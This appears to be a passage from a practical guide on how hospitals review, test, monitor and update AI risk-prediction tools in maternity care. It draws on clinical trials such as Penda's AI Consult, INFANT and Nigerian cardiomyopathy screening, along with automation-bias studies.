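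In a good review, the midwife's screen shows "34-week blood pressure missing" and hides the AI's risk estimate. She measures the woman's blood pressure at 144/92. While she waits 15 minutes to repeat it, she asks about headaches, vision, pain below the ribs and the baby's movements, and finds protein in the woman's urine. The second reading is 142/94. She writes "new high blood pressure, needs obstetric assessment today" and only then opens the estimate, which is 1 in 30. When she adds the new readings, it rises to 1 in 6.

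The midwife's plan stays the same, because two high blood pressure readings and protein in the urine need assessment whatever the tool estimates. She phones the obstetrician and explains the referral to the woman. The obstetrician repeats the measurements, orders blood tests and decides whether this is pre-eclampsia. The midwife has spent about 25 minutes, mostly on care the woman would have needed even without the tool.

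If the reading had been 116/72, the midwife would have entered it and run the tool again. If the new estimate was below the threshold and the woman had no symptoms, the midwife could close the flag and keep the next routine check. If the estimate was still above the threshold, an extra blood pressure check within a few days would be an easy way to resolve the doubt.

In the nominal review, another midwife reaches the same flag at the end of clinic, in a list of 14. Her screen fills in the missing blood pressure with the 31-week reading, 124/78, without marking it as old. She decides the woman is fine and clicks "reviewed" within 20 seconds, but the woman has already gone home with untreated high blood pressure.

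| Record entry | Sound review | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Findings before seeing the estimate | 144/92, then 142/94; protein in urine; no symptoms | None |
| Inputs corrected | Blood pressure at 34 weeks added | None |
| Decision and reason | Same-day obstetric assessment for new high blood pressure | "Reviewed" |
| Handover | Named obstetrician accepted at 11:20 | None |
| What the woman knows | Why she is being referred, and which symptoms to report | Nothing |

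A hospital that counts only completed reviews would count both of these. If the midwife had clicked "agree" and then booked the next visit for two weeks later, that would have been no better.

Staffing largely determines whether women get a substantive review or a nominal one. The short-term model from Li and colleagues, set to 90% sensitivity, would flag about 434 of every 1,000 women at 34 weeks. Reviewing those flags would add 36 hours of appointment time at five minutes each, or less than two and a half hours at 20 seconds each. A manager who budgets only for 20-second reviews has chosen nominal review, even if the written policy requires more.

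### When the advice is wrong

The experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong advice come from outside maternity care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

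| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged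 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. About 70% of the doctors used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

That trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

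These experiments may exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice, because a third or half of the advice was wrong and no real patient was at risk. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real consultations by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

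The results also apply better to maternity tools that assign labels than to those that estimate risk. Labelling a message "not an emergency" can be plainly wrong, as a mammogram rating can, but a risk estimate of 1 in 30 is not wrong just because the woman stays well. The greater danger with such estimates may be that staff see dozens of false alarms for each true case and stop paying attention.

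### Explanations, citations and warning lights

The reviewer may not notice a mistake even when the AI's recommendation comes with an explanation. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how a persuasive explanation can mislead. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered questions unaided, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but while correcting 110 wrong answers they also abandoned 23 right ones.

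Doctors were much more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the sources looked, so other features of the questions may explain part of the gap. Forming a view first is a useful safeguard but a weak one by itself, since all these doctors had committed to an answer first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers in these cases.

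Clinicians also like explanations, but liking an explanation is a poor reason to trust it. In the Bangladeshi maternity care study by Yesmin and colleagues, participants preferred the fullest explanation in 30 of 42 responses. The researchers asked about preference, clarity and trust, but did not test whether anyone caught an error. An explanation can also describe a model faithfully without giving the clinician a good reason to believe its prediction. In this study, the model's strongest predictor was a score for access to health care, which was synthetic data the researchers had added to the patient records.

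Warnings about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But a green light could falsely reassure the doctor if all the models make the same mistake.

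*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's output is easier than doing the task alone. This favours an explanation such as "blood pressure 124/78, taken three weeks ago" over a chart of feature weights, because a midwife can check the reading with a cuff in a few minutes.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence that review can work in a busy clinic comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Penda's AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes for possible mistakes.

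The tool runs each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, so she has already recorded her own view. A green tick means the tool found no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. The nominal review at 34 weeks had no such alert.

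Penda learned much of this by trial and error. In the first version, clinicians had to request advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. In a later version, Penda tried running the check as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also made red alerts harder to trigger because there were too many about incomplete histories.

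The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and half the clinicians at each clinic had the AI Consult tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The drop in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer for every 14 visits.

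Installing the software was not enough to get clinicians to resolve its alerts. In the first month, 35–40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. That share fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians whose alerts were hidden.

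OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors rated written notes, so better documentation may explain some of the improvement. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether AI Consult benefits patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses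 and treatment plans. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Clinicians in the trial also ignored good advice, the opposite error from automation bias. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians probably ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Unlike Penda's earlier coaching campaign, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

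A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect, and that on any other day she would have sent the baby home. This case shows that the tool can help, but not how often it does. The trial also excluded routine antenatal visits, so its results are more relevant to designing a review than to predicting complications in pregnancy.

### Women without a flag

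Reviewing flagged cases can remove false alarms, but it can't find cases the tool missed. In the worked example of 10,000 women, the tool flags 225 of 300 future cases, so reviewing the flags can't raise sensitivity above 75%. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 25 of those 225, sensitivity falls to 67%.

Staff may also look less carefully when the tool flags nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this pattern in aviation and monitoring work, where people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. Research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* found that incorrect computer prompts caused mammogram readers to miss cancers they had identified correctly without help. Doctors still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the diagnosis showed a green tick, and a treatment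 error in 33.6% of visits where its last check of the treatment showed one.

The procedure for unflagged women has to work as if the clinic had no tool. The midwife can flag a woman herself, and her flag goes into the same queue as the tool's flags, with the same response time. If the tool gave no result because data were missing, the midwife uses the clinic's ordinary list of risk factors.

Whoever diagnoses pre-eclampsia should check whether the tool had flagged the woman and report the case if it had not. Reading a random sample of unflagged records works badly for a 12-week prediction, because a sample of 200 unflagged women would contain fewer than two future cases and nobody could identify them from the notes. Sampling does help with message triage, where a clinician can recognise an emergency from the message.

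### Does review make a modest tool safe?

Penda's managers felt confident expanding AI Consult partly because clinicians made every final decision. This is sensible because a tool and a clinician tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. A midwife who measures blood pressure also has information the model lacks. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors corrected nearly five times as many answers as they made worse. A tool that only has to prompt an examination can help even if it is often wrong.

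Critics reply that this assumes a reviewer with time, authority and an independent source of information. Many reviewers have none of these. For *Human Factors Methods in Developing AI and Machine Learning High-Risk Prediction Models* (2025), Mosaly, Tracton and colleagues interviewed American obstetric staff, who described needless alerts and a messaging system that did not track urgent messages. Under such conditions, the review may protect the hospital more than the woman, because a clinician's name is always on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

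Clinicians often accept wrong advice and often reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably prevent this, which refutes the strong form of the first view. But Penda's clinicians made fewer errors after the organisation invested in coaching and design, which is evidence against dismissing review as a formality. It is still unclear from these studies whether clinician review of a maternity prediction tool's output improves women's health. Mosaly and colleagues cite a review of 39 models of serious maternal complications in which no study had evaluated clinical use.

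People who disagree about whether clinician review is a safeguard are partly talking about different tools. Review is a real safeguard when the clinician can make a quick check that doesn't depend on the software, such as measuring blood pressure or phoning the patient to ask about bleeding. It is much weaker when the clinician sees only the score and the data that produced it. A hospital should not buy the second kind of tool unless it performs well enough to be safe even when the reviewer simply agrees with the score.

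### Professional guidance and liability

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also calls for clear accountability when something goes wrong, and discusses compensating patients without requiring them to prove fault.

The obstetric bodies have more specific guidance on prediction and triage. In 2019, the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) recommended that clinics screen women for pre-eclampsia in the first trimester with a combined algorithm and offer aspirin to those at high risk. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) instead uses its checklist of risk factors. In Britain, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) published advice in 2023 on maternity triage, which is how staff prioritise women with urgent problems.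 None of these documents gives a procedure for reviewing an AI flag.

Professional guidelines matter to the reviewer because courts consider them when deciding what reasonable care is. If a woman's history qualifies her for aspirin under ACOG's criteria, an American doctor who withholds it only because a model did not flag her would need a good explanation.

Liability varies by country, but in the United States and England a negligence claim generally depends on whether the clinician did what a competent professional would have done and, if not, whether that failure caused harm. The clinician's agreement with the software doesn't settle either question.

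- **She follows a wrong flag.** The clinician may be liable if a competent colleague would have checked first, for example by measuring blood pressure before starting drugs to lower it.
- **She overrides a correct flag.** This is not automatically negligent. A recorded examination that reasonably pointed the other way is a good defence, while "reviewed" with no findings is a poor one.
- **She relies on the absence of a flag.** She remains responsible for acting on symptoms that a competent clinician would have recognised.

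The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may be at fault itself if it gave them 20 seconds to review each flag or used the tool outside its intended use. The maker may be liable for a defective product or misleading instructions. American makers can argue that a clinician exercised independent judgement before their product could affect the patient's care, and US courts have not consistently treated software as a product. New EU rules do treat software as a product, and they apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

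Fear of blame could push clinicians to follow every flag, since a missed case might lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary referral rarely does. If most of the tool's flags are false alarms, this would fill the assessment unit with healthy women. A hospital can reduce the pressure by stating in its policy that it will support a reasoned override, even if the woman later becomes ill.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not warned a diabetic woman of a risk of vaginal birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A midwife who overrides a flag should therefore also consider whether the woman would want to know about it, as she usually would.

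Before launch, the hospital should confirm that its insurance covers everyone who will use the tool, including any community health workers it does not employ. It should also check the maker's contract for clauses that make the hospital pay the whole cost of a software error because a clinician reviewed the output.

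## Testing the tool with its users and monitoring it afterwards

By now the hospital has a threshold, a triage plan and a review procedure, but has not yet tested them. Four kinds of test can show whether they work. They are ordered from least to most expensive, so the hospital can skip the later ones if the tool fails an early one.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
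| Validation on outside data | Whether the tool's rankings, risks and threshold hold in a new place | Whether it copes with live data |
| Silent trial | Whether inputs arrive correctly and on time, how many flags to expect, and how accurate they are locally | How staff and women respond |
| Small live trial with observation | Whether staff understand the flags and act on them, and what else changes in the clinic | Whether anyone's health improves |
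| Randomised trial on outcomes | Whether women or babies do better than with current care | Whether the result lasts once the tool or the clinic changes |

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live data but hides the output from the people giving care. A hospital can ask the maker for the first and last kinds of evidence, but it has to run the middle two tests itself because they concern its own records and staff.

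### Outside data, and why the threshold needs its own check

Cardiomyopathy is a weakness of the heart muscle whose symptoms resemble those of ordinary late pregnancy. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a model that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The model's developers had trained it on patients whose average age was over 60. The researchers ran it on stored recordings from 1,820 women in four countries who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and compared its output with ultrasound scans of the heart.

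The older version had an AUROC of 0.865, but at its preset threshold it found only 46% of the women with weak hearts. The newer version, retrained on more data, had an AUROC of 0.925 and found 64%. In Pakistan it found 4 of the 18 women with weak hearts, although its AUROC there was 0.887. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this low sensitivity. The model ranked the Pakistani women fairly well, so the problem came largely from a threshold that did not suit them.

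The headline figures also leave out 57 recordings that failed the software's quality check. When Adedinsewo and colleagues counted each as an error, the newer version's positive predictive value fell from 59% to 43%. A buyer should ask how a validation study counted women for whom the tool gave no result.

### The silent trial

The Pakistani recordings also had digital measurements that did not match the printed traces, and the researchers had to correct them before running the model. A silent trial can reveal this kind of mismatch in its first week, before it affects anyone's care.

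Measuring local accuracy takes longer. If a clinic screened 10,000 women a year with the invented 12-week tool, four months of silent running would include about 100 women who later developed pre-eclampsia, but the clinic would have to wait about six more months for the last births. If the tool flagged 75 of the 100, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 66% and 82%. The lower end of that range is just high enough to satisfy a clinic that had set a minimum of 65%. A one-month trial would be too short to show whether the tool met that minimum.

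During those months, some women whom the tool would have flagged go without aspirin. This is defensible while nobody knows whether the tool works locally, and clinicians still use the usual checklist, but it is a reason to end the silent period once there are enough cases. Hiding the flags is harder to justify for a tool that sorts messages. A nurse outside the care team should read that tool's hidden emergency flags as they arrive and step in if nobody has answered the woman.

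### Watching people use it

The best recent example of a small live trial comes from England. Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool is a website that estimates a woman's risk of preterm birth and placental problems, then recommends a care pathway. It uses the Fetal Medicine Foundation algorithm for the placental assessment. Carter, Anumba and colleagues (2026), in *Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool*, studied its introduction in NHS maternity services to prepare for a randomised trial. Three of the four participating services launched the tool.

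The first problem was getting women onto the system. The developers expected women to register themselves before their first appointment, but many arrived unregistered, and some had searched app stores for the system when it was a website. Staff worried that the women left out were those most likely to have poor outcomes. Once staff could register women on their behalf, registration rose from about 70% to 90%.

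Of 73 staff who answered the question, 26 had been concerned about a risk result at least once, and 13 of 91 said they had received no training. One woman left her appointment in tears because nobody had properly explained why she was high risk. Under the tool's rules, staff can add to the recommended care but never reduce it. This protects women from having a risk result dismissed in a hurry, but a midwife who recognises a false alarm cannot cancel the extra care.

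The shares of women in each risk group were close to what the developers expected. For example, 7.9% were at high risk of placental problems in May 2023, against an expected 8%. This makes a major technical fault unlikely, but it does not show that the tool flagged the right women. The services needed outcome data to check that, but staff had completed the outcome form for only 2,562 of 21,132 registered pregnancies. To fill it in, they had to retype information that was already in the hospital record.

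Carter and colleagues responded by encouraging hospitals to complete the form first for women with poor outcomes. This helps reveal harm, but it makes the completed forms useless for estimating accuracy because they overrepresent complications. The planned trial will take outcomes from hospital records instead. Any hospital should link the tool to those records before launch, since busy staff will not maintain a second set for long.

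The study also found effects outside the appointment. Growth scans fell from about 2 to 1.6 per pregnancy at one service, while specialist preterm birth clinics became busier. The study had no comparison group, so Carter and colleagues could not show how much of the change in scans was due to the tool.

### From an accurate flag to a healthier woman

A flag helps only if staff act on it and the action works. In the worked example of 10,000 women, the tool flags 225 of the 300 who would develop pre-eclampsia. Suppose staff offer aspirin to 80% of flagged women, 82% of those take it, and it prevents 60% of cases among women who take it. Using the tool would then prevent about 89 cases (225 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.60), or 30% of the 300, even though its sensitivity is 75%.

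The clinic was already preventing some of those cases. If its old checklist identified 120 of the 300, with the same offer rate, uptake and effect, the clinic prevented about 47. Switching to the tool would then prevent 42 more cases per 10,000 women. A trial would need roughly 40,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. This is one reason so few tools have outcome trials and makers prefer to report accuracy.

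### INFANT: better alerts, the same outcomes

One maternity trial, INFANT, did reach that size. It tested software that read the cardiotocograph during labour and showed a blue, yellow or red alert, without recommending what to do. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, randomly assigned 47,062 women at 24 units in the UK and Ireland to monitoring with or without the alerts.

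The main outcome combined deaths with serious illness that suggested a lack of oxygen during labour. It affected 172 of 23,263 babies with the alerts and 171 of 23,351 without them. The risk ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so a reduction of more than about 18% is unlikely. Development was also similar between the groups in a sample of the children followed to age two.

In Brocklehurst and colleagues' review of the worst outcomes, experts judged that poor care had probably affected the outcome in 14 of 35 cases with the alerts and 13 of 36 without. Staff had mostly seen the abnormal trace but had not made the right decision afterwards. The software did not help with that decision, and the trial provided no extra training in it. These findings did not support the researchers' assumption that much poor care in labour happens because staff fail to recognise an abnormal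 trace.

Many alerts were also wrong. An expert checked 473 traces with a red alert and considered 58% valid. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. The software did not account for other facts that affect how a clinician reads a trace, such as how long labour had lasted.

Critics argue that the trial's design may have hidden a real benefit. The same staff cared for women in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and then read other traces better. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* raises this objection and adds that staff may also have performed better because they knew they were in a study. But the share of bad outcomes linked to poor care was similar to that in earlier research, so there is little sign that care without the alerts had improved.

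More fundamentally, the trace itself may contain too little information about which babies are in danger for a more accurate reading to help much. In a commentary on the trial published under the same title, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) note that continuous monitoring reduces seizures in newborns compared with listening at intervals, but has no other clear benefit for babies and leads to more operative deliveries. According to *Smart Pregnancy*, there is still no definitive evidence that continuous monitoring reduces newborn deaths.

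The case review makes the first explanation the most convincing, though several could be true at once. Babies did no better when staff had the alerts, but staff did not simply ignore the software. They took slightly more fetal blood samples with the alerts than without them (10.3% of women against 9.5%), and yellow alerts recurred less often.

Later work has not overturned the result. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* reports that recent reviews found no improvement in deaths, seizures or unnecessary interventions. It argues that software which imitates a human reader only adds a second opinion of the same kind, and that a useful tool would have to detect something people cannot easily see. Developers still test for agreement with people. In *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, Pardasani, Vitullo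 and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for GE HealthCare, compared the company's software with nurses on stored traces from five American hospitals. Software that matches nurses may be useful where nurses are scarce, but INFANT suggests that it would not by itself make births safer.

### More diagnoses in Nigeria

A trial in Nigeria, where cardiomyopathy around childbirth is unusually common, had a more encouraging main result. Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues randomly assigned 1,232 women at six hospitals to usual care or AI screening, and 1,195 completed the first visit (*Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, 2024). In the AI group, separate models checked recordings from a digital stethoscope and an electrocardiogram for weak pumping of the heart.

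Screening with the stethoscope identified the condition in 24 of 587 women, compared with 12 of 608 in usual care (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). The standard electrocardiogram model identified 20, not significantly more than usual care. *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments* reports that the stethoscope led to one extra diagnosis for every 47 women screened. It also reports that about half of Nigerian women with the condition die after diagnosis, so finding it sooner could matter a great deal if treatment follows.

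The trial did not test whether hospitals could provide heart scans for the women the tool flagged, as they would have to in routine care. Every woman in the AI group had a scan at the start, whatever the tool showed. At the first visit, the stethoscope flagged 122 of the 580 women with usable recordings, and 22 of those flags were correct. The lead researcher told Medical Xpress (2024) that the next steps were to evaluate usability, adoption by Nigerian staff and the effect on patient care.

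Adedinsewo and colleagues recorded health outcomes only as exploratory measures and did not adjust the comparisons for the number of outcomes they tested. Complications affected 100 women in the AI group and 104 in usual care. Twelve women in the AI group died, compared with three in usual care (hazard ratio 4.20, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 14.87). The researchers reported no serious adverse events related to taking part. The trial provides good evidence that AI screening finds more heart dysfunction, but does not yet show that women benefit.

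### A trial in Singapore

A registered trial at Singapore's National University Hospital compares maternity care with and without showing clinicians an AI risk grade. The entry on Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes a plan to enrol 1,700 women before 14 weeks of pregnancy. In one group, clinicians see a grade of "high risk" or "low risk" in the first trimester and again at 31–34 weeks. In the other group, the software also grades each woman, but nobody sees the grade until the study ends.

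All clinicians must follow the same protocols for high-risk and low-risk women, so any difference between the randomised groups should come from the grading. The hidden grades also create a silent trial within the randomised one, which will show what happened to women whom the software graded high risk without their clinicians' knowledge.

The main outcome combines severe complications for mother or baby, including heavy bleeding, admission to intensive care and death. If 10% of women have this outcome, a figure assumed here, a trial of 1,700 has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI grading cuts the rate to about 6.3%. That would be a large effect for a risk label, so a null result would not rule out a modest benefit. The trial also excludes women who are not proficient in English, so it won't show whether the tool works for them. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives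 September 2026 as the expected date for the final main outcomes.

Bashir and colleagues, who searched for studies published up to December 2025, list the absence of prospective impact trials among the field's main weaknesses. This is slightly too strong, because INFANT was such a trial, but it is fair for tools that predict complications. Neither of the closest trials published since the start of 2025 tested such a tool. The PROMPTS trial evaluated a whole messaging service, and the AI Consult trial excluded routine antenatal visits.

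### What to monitor after launch

Without an outcome trial, the hospital's own monitoring is the main protection against a tool that does harm or stops working. Bashir and colleagues warn that even a good model can deteriorate as obesity becomes more common, diagnostic criteria change or new guidelines alter treatment.

This table gives invented values for the 12-week tool in a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year. It assumes that all flagged women take aspirin, which prevents 60% of cases.

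| Figure | How often | Expected | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Monthly | 100 of 833 women | Under 81 or over 118 | Under 72 or over 127 |
| No result because of missing data | Monthly | 3% of women | Over 5% | Over 10% |
| Aspirin conversation before 16 weeks | Monthly | 95% of flagged women | Under 90% | No pause; find more staff time |
| Senior clinician agrees with the reviewer, in 50 sampled decisions | Quarterly | At least 45 | Under 45 | Under 35 |
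| Flagged women who develop pre-eclampsia | Quarterly | 22 of 299 | Under 14 or over 31 | Not on this figure alone |
| Unflagged women who develop it (missed cases) | Quarterly | 19 of 2,201 | 28 or more | 32 or more |

The limits for flags and missed cases allow for chance variation. If nothing is wrong, the number of flags will fall outside the "investigate" limits about one month in 20, and outside the "pause" limits less than once in 20 years. A smaller clinic needs wider limits or longer monitoring periods.

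The number of women the tool flags gives the earliest warning of a problem, because pregnancy outcomes are not known until about six months after screening. To find missed cases, the hospital has to trace every birth, including those at other hospitals, rather than rely on the cases staff remember to report. It should report the number of women it could not trace alongside the result.

The 50 sampled decisions should include both overrides and flags that the reviewer followed. The senior clinician judges each case from the findings, without seeing the reviewer's decision. A low override rate could mean either that the flags are good or that nobody is checking them.

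The hospital also needs each figure by subgroup, but a subgroup of 500 women a year produces only about five flags a month and 15 cases a year. With so few, results would cross quarterly limits mostly by chance. It is better to review small subgroups once a year, publish the counts and pool results with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool. For a message service, staff should check response times daily, because a slow response to one emergency can do serious harm.

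A pause means hiding the output from staff while the tool keeps running, so the hospital can find the fault and see when it has gone. Meanwhile, the clinic goes back to its checklist. Someone must also trace the women the faulty tool has already assessed. This is urgent if the tool guides who is offered aspirin, because women who have not started it by 16 weeks of pregnancy may lose most of the benefit.

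### When successful treatment makes the tool look wrong

The worked example shows how far treatment can distort a tool's apparent accuracy. In the silent trial, nobody acts on the flags, and 225 of the 1,195 flagged women develop pre-eclampsia. After launch, all 1,195 take aspirin, which prevents 60% of those cases, so only 90 become ill. The tool is equally accurate in the first two columns of results. In the last column, the tool has got worse and aspirin has no effect.

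| | Silent trial | Good tool, aspirin works | Faulty tool, no benefit from aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged women who become ill | 225 of 1,195 (18.8%) | 90 of 1,195 (7.5%) | 90 of 1,195 (7.5%) |
| Unflagged women who become ill | 75 of 8,805 (0.9%) | 75 of 8,805 (0.9%) | 210 of 8,805 (2.4%) |
| All cases | 300 | 165 | 300 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 75% | 55% | 30% |

An analyst who looked only at flagged women after launch would conclude that the tool overstates risk by a factor of two and a half. Recalibrating it on the new data would be a serious mistake, because a woman whose risk is 10% without aspirin would then get an estimate of 4%, fall below the 5% threshold and no longer be offered the aspirin that had reduced her risk to 4%.

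The recalibrated tool would no longer flag any woman whose untreated risk is between 5% and 12.5%. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, about 52 women in this group would become ill without aspirin, and aspirin would have kept about 31 of them well. The tool would also estimate these women's risk at only two-fifths of its real level, because they would no longer be taking aspirin.

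The hospital can distinguish missed cases from the effect of treatment by tracking pre-eclampsia among the women the tool did not flag. Their care has not changed, so their rate should stay near 0.9%. If it rises to 2.4%, the tool is missing cases. If it stays the same and total cases fall, treatment is the more likely explanation, although the hospital should check that pre-eclampsia has not become rarer for some other reason.

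The hospital should keep the silent-trial results as its baseline and record who was offered aspirin and who took it. The rule that women given a 5% risk should have an observed risk of 4–6% applies to the silent trial, not to treated women. Comparing flagged women who took aspirin with those who declined is unreliable because the two groups differ in other ways. If a flag leads only to an extra phone call of uncertain value, the hospital can randomly withhold some calls and compare outcomes, but it could not ethically withhold aspirin from women at high risk.

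The opposite error can also occur when staff test flagged women more often. They will find mild disease that they would have missed in other women, which makes the flags look more accurate than they are. The Nigerian researchers avoided this when they measured their tool's accuracy, because everyone in the AI group had a heart scan.

### Changing the threshold or the model

The two versions of the electrocardiogram model show why even an improved model needs local approval. At the hospital in Georgia, USA, the new version found 18 of 24 cases instead of 12, and raised 16 false alarms instead of 11. Most clinicians would accept that trade-off, but flags rose from 23 to 34, so the hospital would need about 50% more heart scans. In Pakistan, the new version found no more cases than the old one.

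The preset cut-off also changed, from about 0.56 to 0.11. These numbers are raw scores on different scales. A hospital that installed the new model but kept the old cut-off could miss many women without getting an error message.

Adedinsewo and colleagues report that the developers made the update under a predetermined change control plan. With such a plan, the FDA approves in advance which changes a maker may make and how it must test them, so the maker need not apply again for each one. The plan settles whether the maker may release the update. The hospital still has to decide whether to use it:

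1. The person proposing the change writes down the reason and the expected effect.
2. An analyst runs the old and new versions on the same local records and counts who gains or loses a flag, in total and by subgroup.
3. The maker confirms in writing that its authorisation or certificate covers the change.
4. The managers whose staff will handle the flags agree to the new workload.
5. A group including a midwife, an obstetrician, the analyst and a woman who has used the service approves or rejects the change.
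6. The new version runs silently before it replaces the old one, and staff keep the old one ready to restore.

Changing a threshold requires the same steps, except that the maker's confirmation is needed only if the new value falls outside the maker's instructions. If the hospital changes a threshold because of staffing, it should set a date to review the new threshold.

The approval should also specify what happens to women already receiving maternity care. Staff using Tommy's tool worried about making errors while women who had booked before its launch were still on the old pathway. The simplest rule is that a woman keeps the plan based on her original result unless the change shows that she missed useful care.

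During the planned trial of Tommy's tool, the developers will allow only minor bug fixes and safety changes. This restriction is necessary to know which version the trial tested. After the trial, they plan to add translations and connect the tool to hospital records. Both changes could affect how people use it, so the hospitals would then need to repeat at least the small live test.

### Reporting an incident

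A tool with 75% sensitivity is expected to miss 75 of 300 cases, so a missed case is not always a malfunction. Ordinary misses belong in the quarterly figures. An incident is an event in which the tool, or the way people used it, may have caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a result attached to the wrong woman, a flag that never reached anyone, and a reassuring result that led a nurse to dismiss symptoms. When an unflagged woman becomes seriously ill, someone has to check whether the case was an ordinary miss or an incident.

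Suppose a woman develops severe pre-eclampsia at 31 weeks, and a review finds that a midwife entered her blood pressure at 12 weeks as 104 instead of 140. Clinicians treat the woman first. The person who discovered the error then saves the inputs, output, model version and a copy of the screen before an update overwrites them. The same person files a report in the hospital's incident system and calls the person who can pause the tool, who checks whether other women's records contain similar errors and whether the software should have flagged the reading. The clinical team tells the woman what happened. In England, a legal duty of candour requires this if the incident caused moderate or worse harm.

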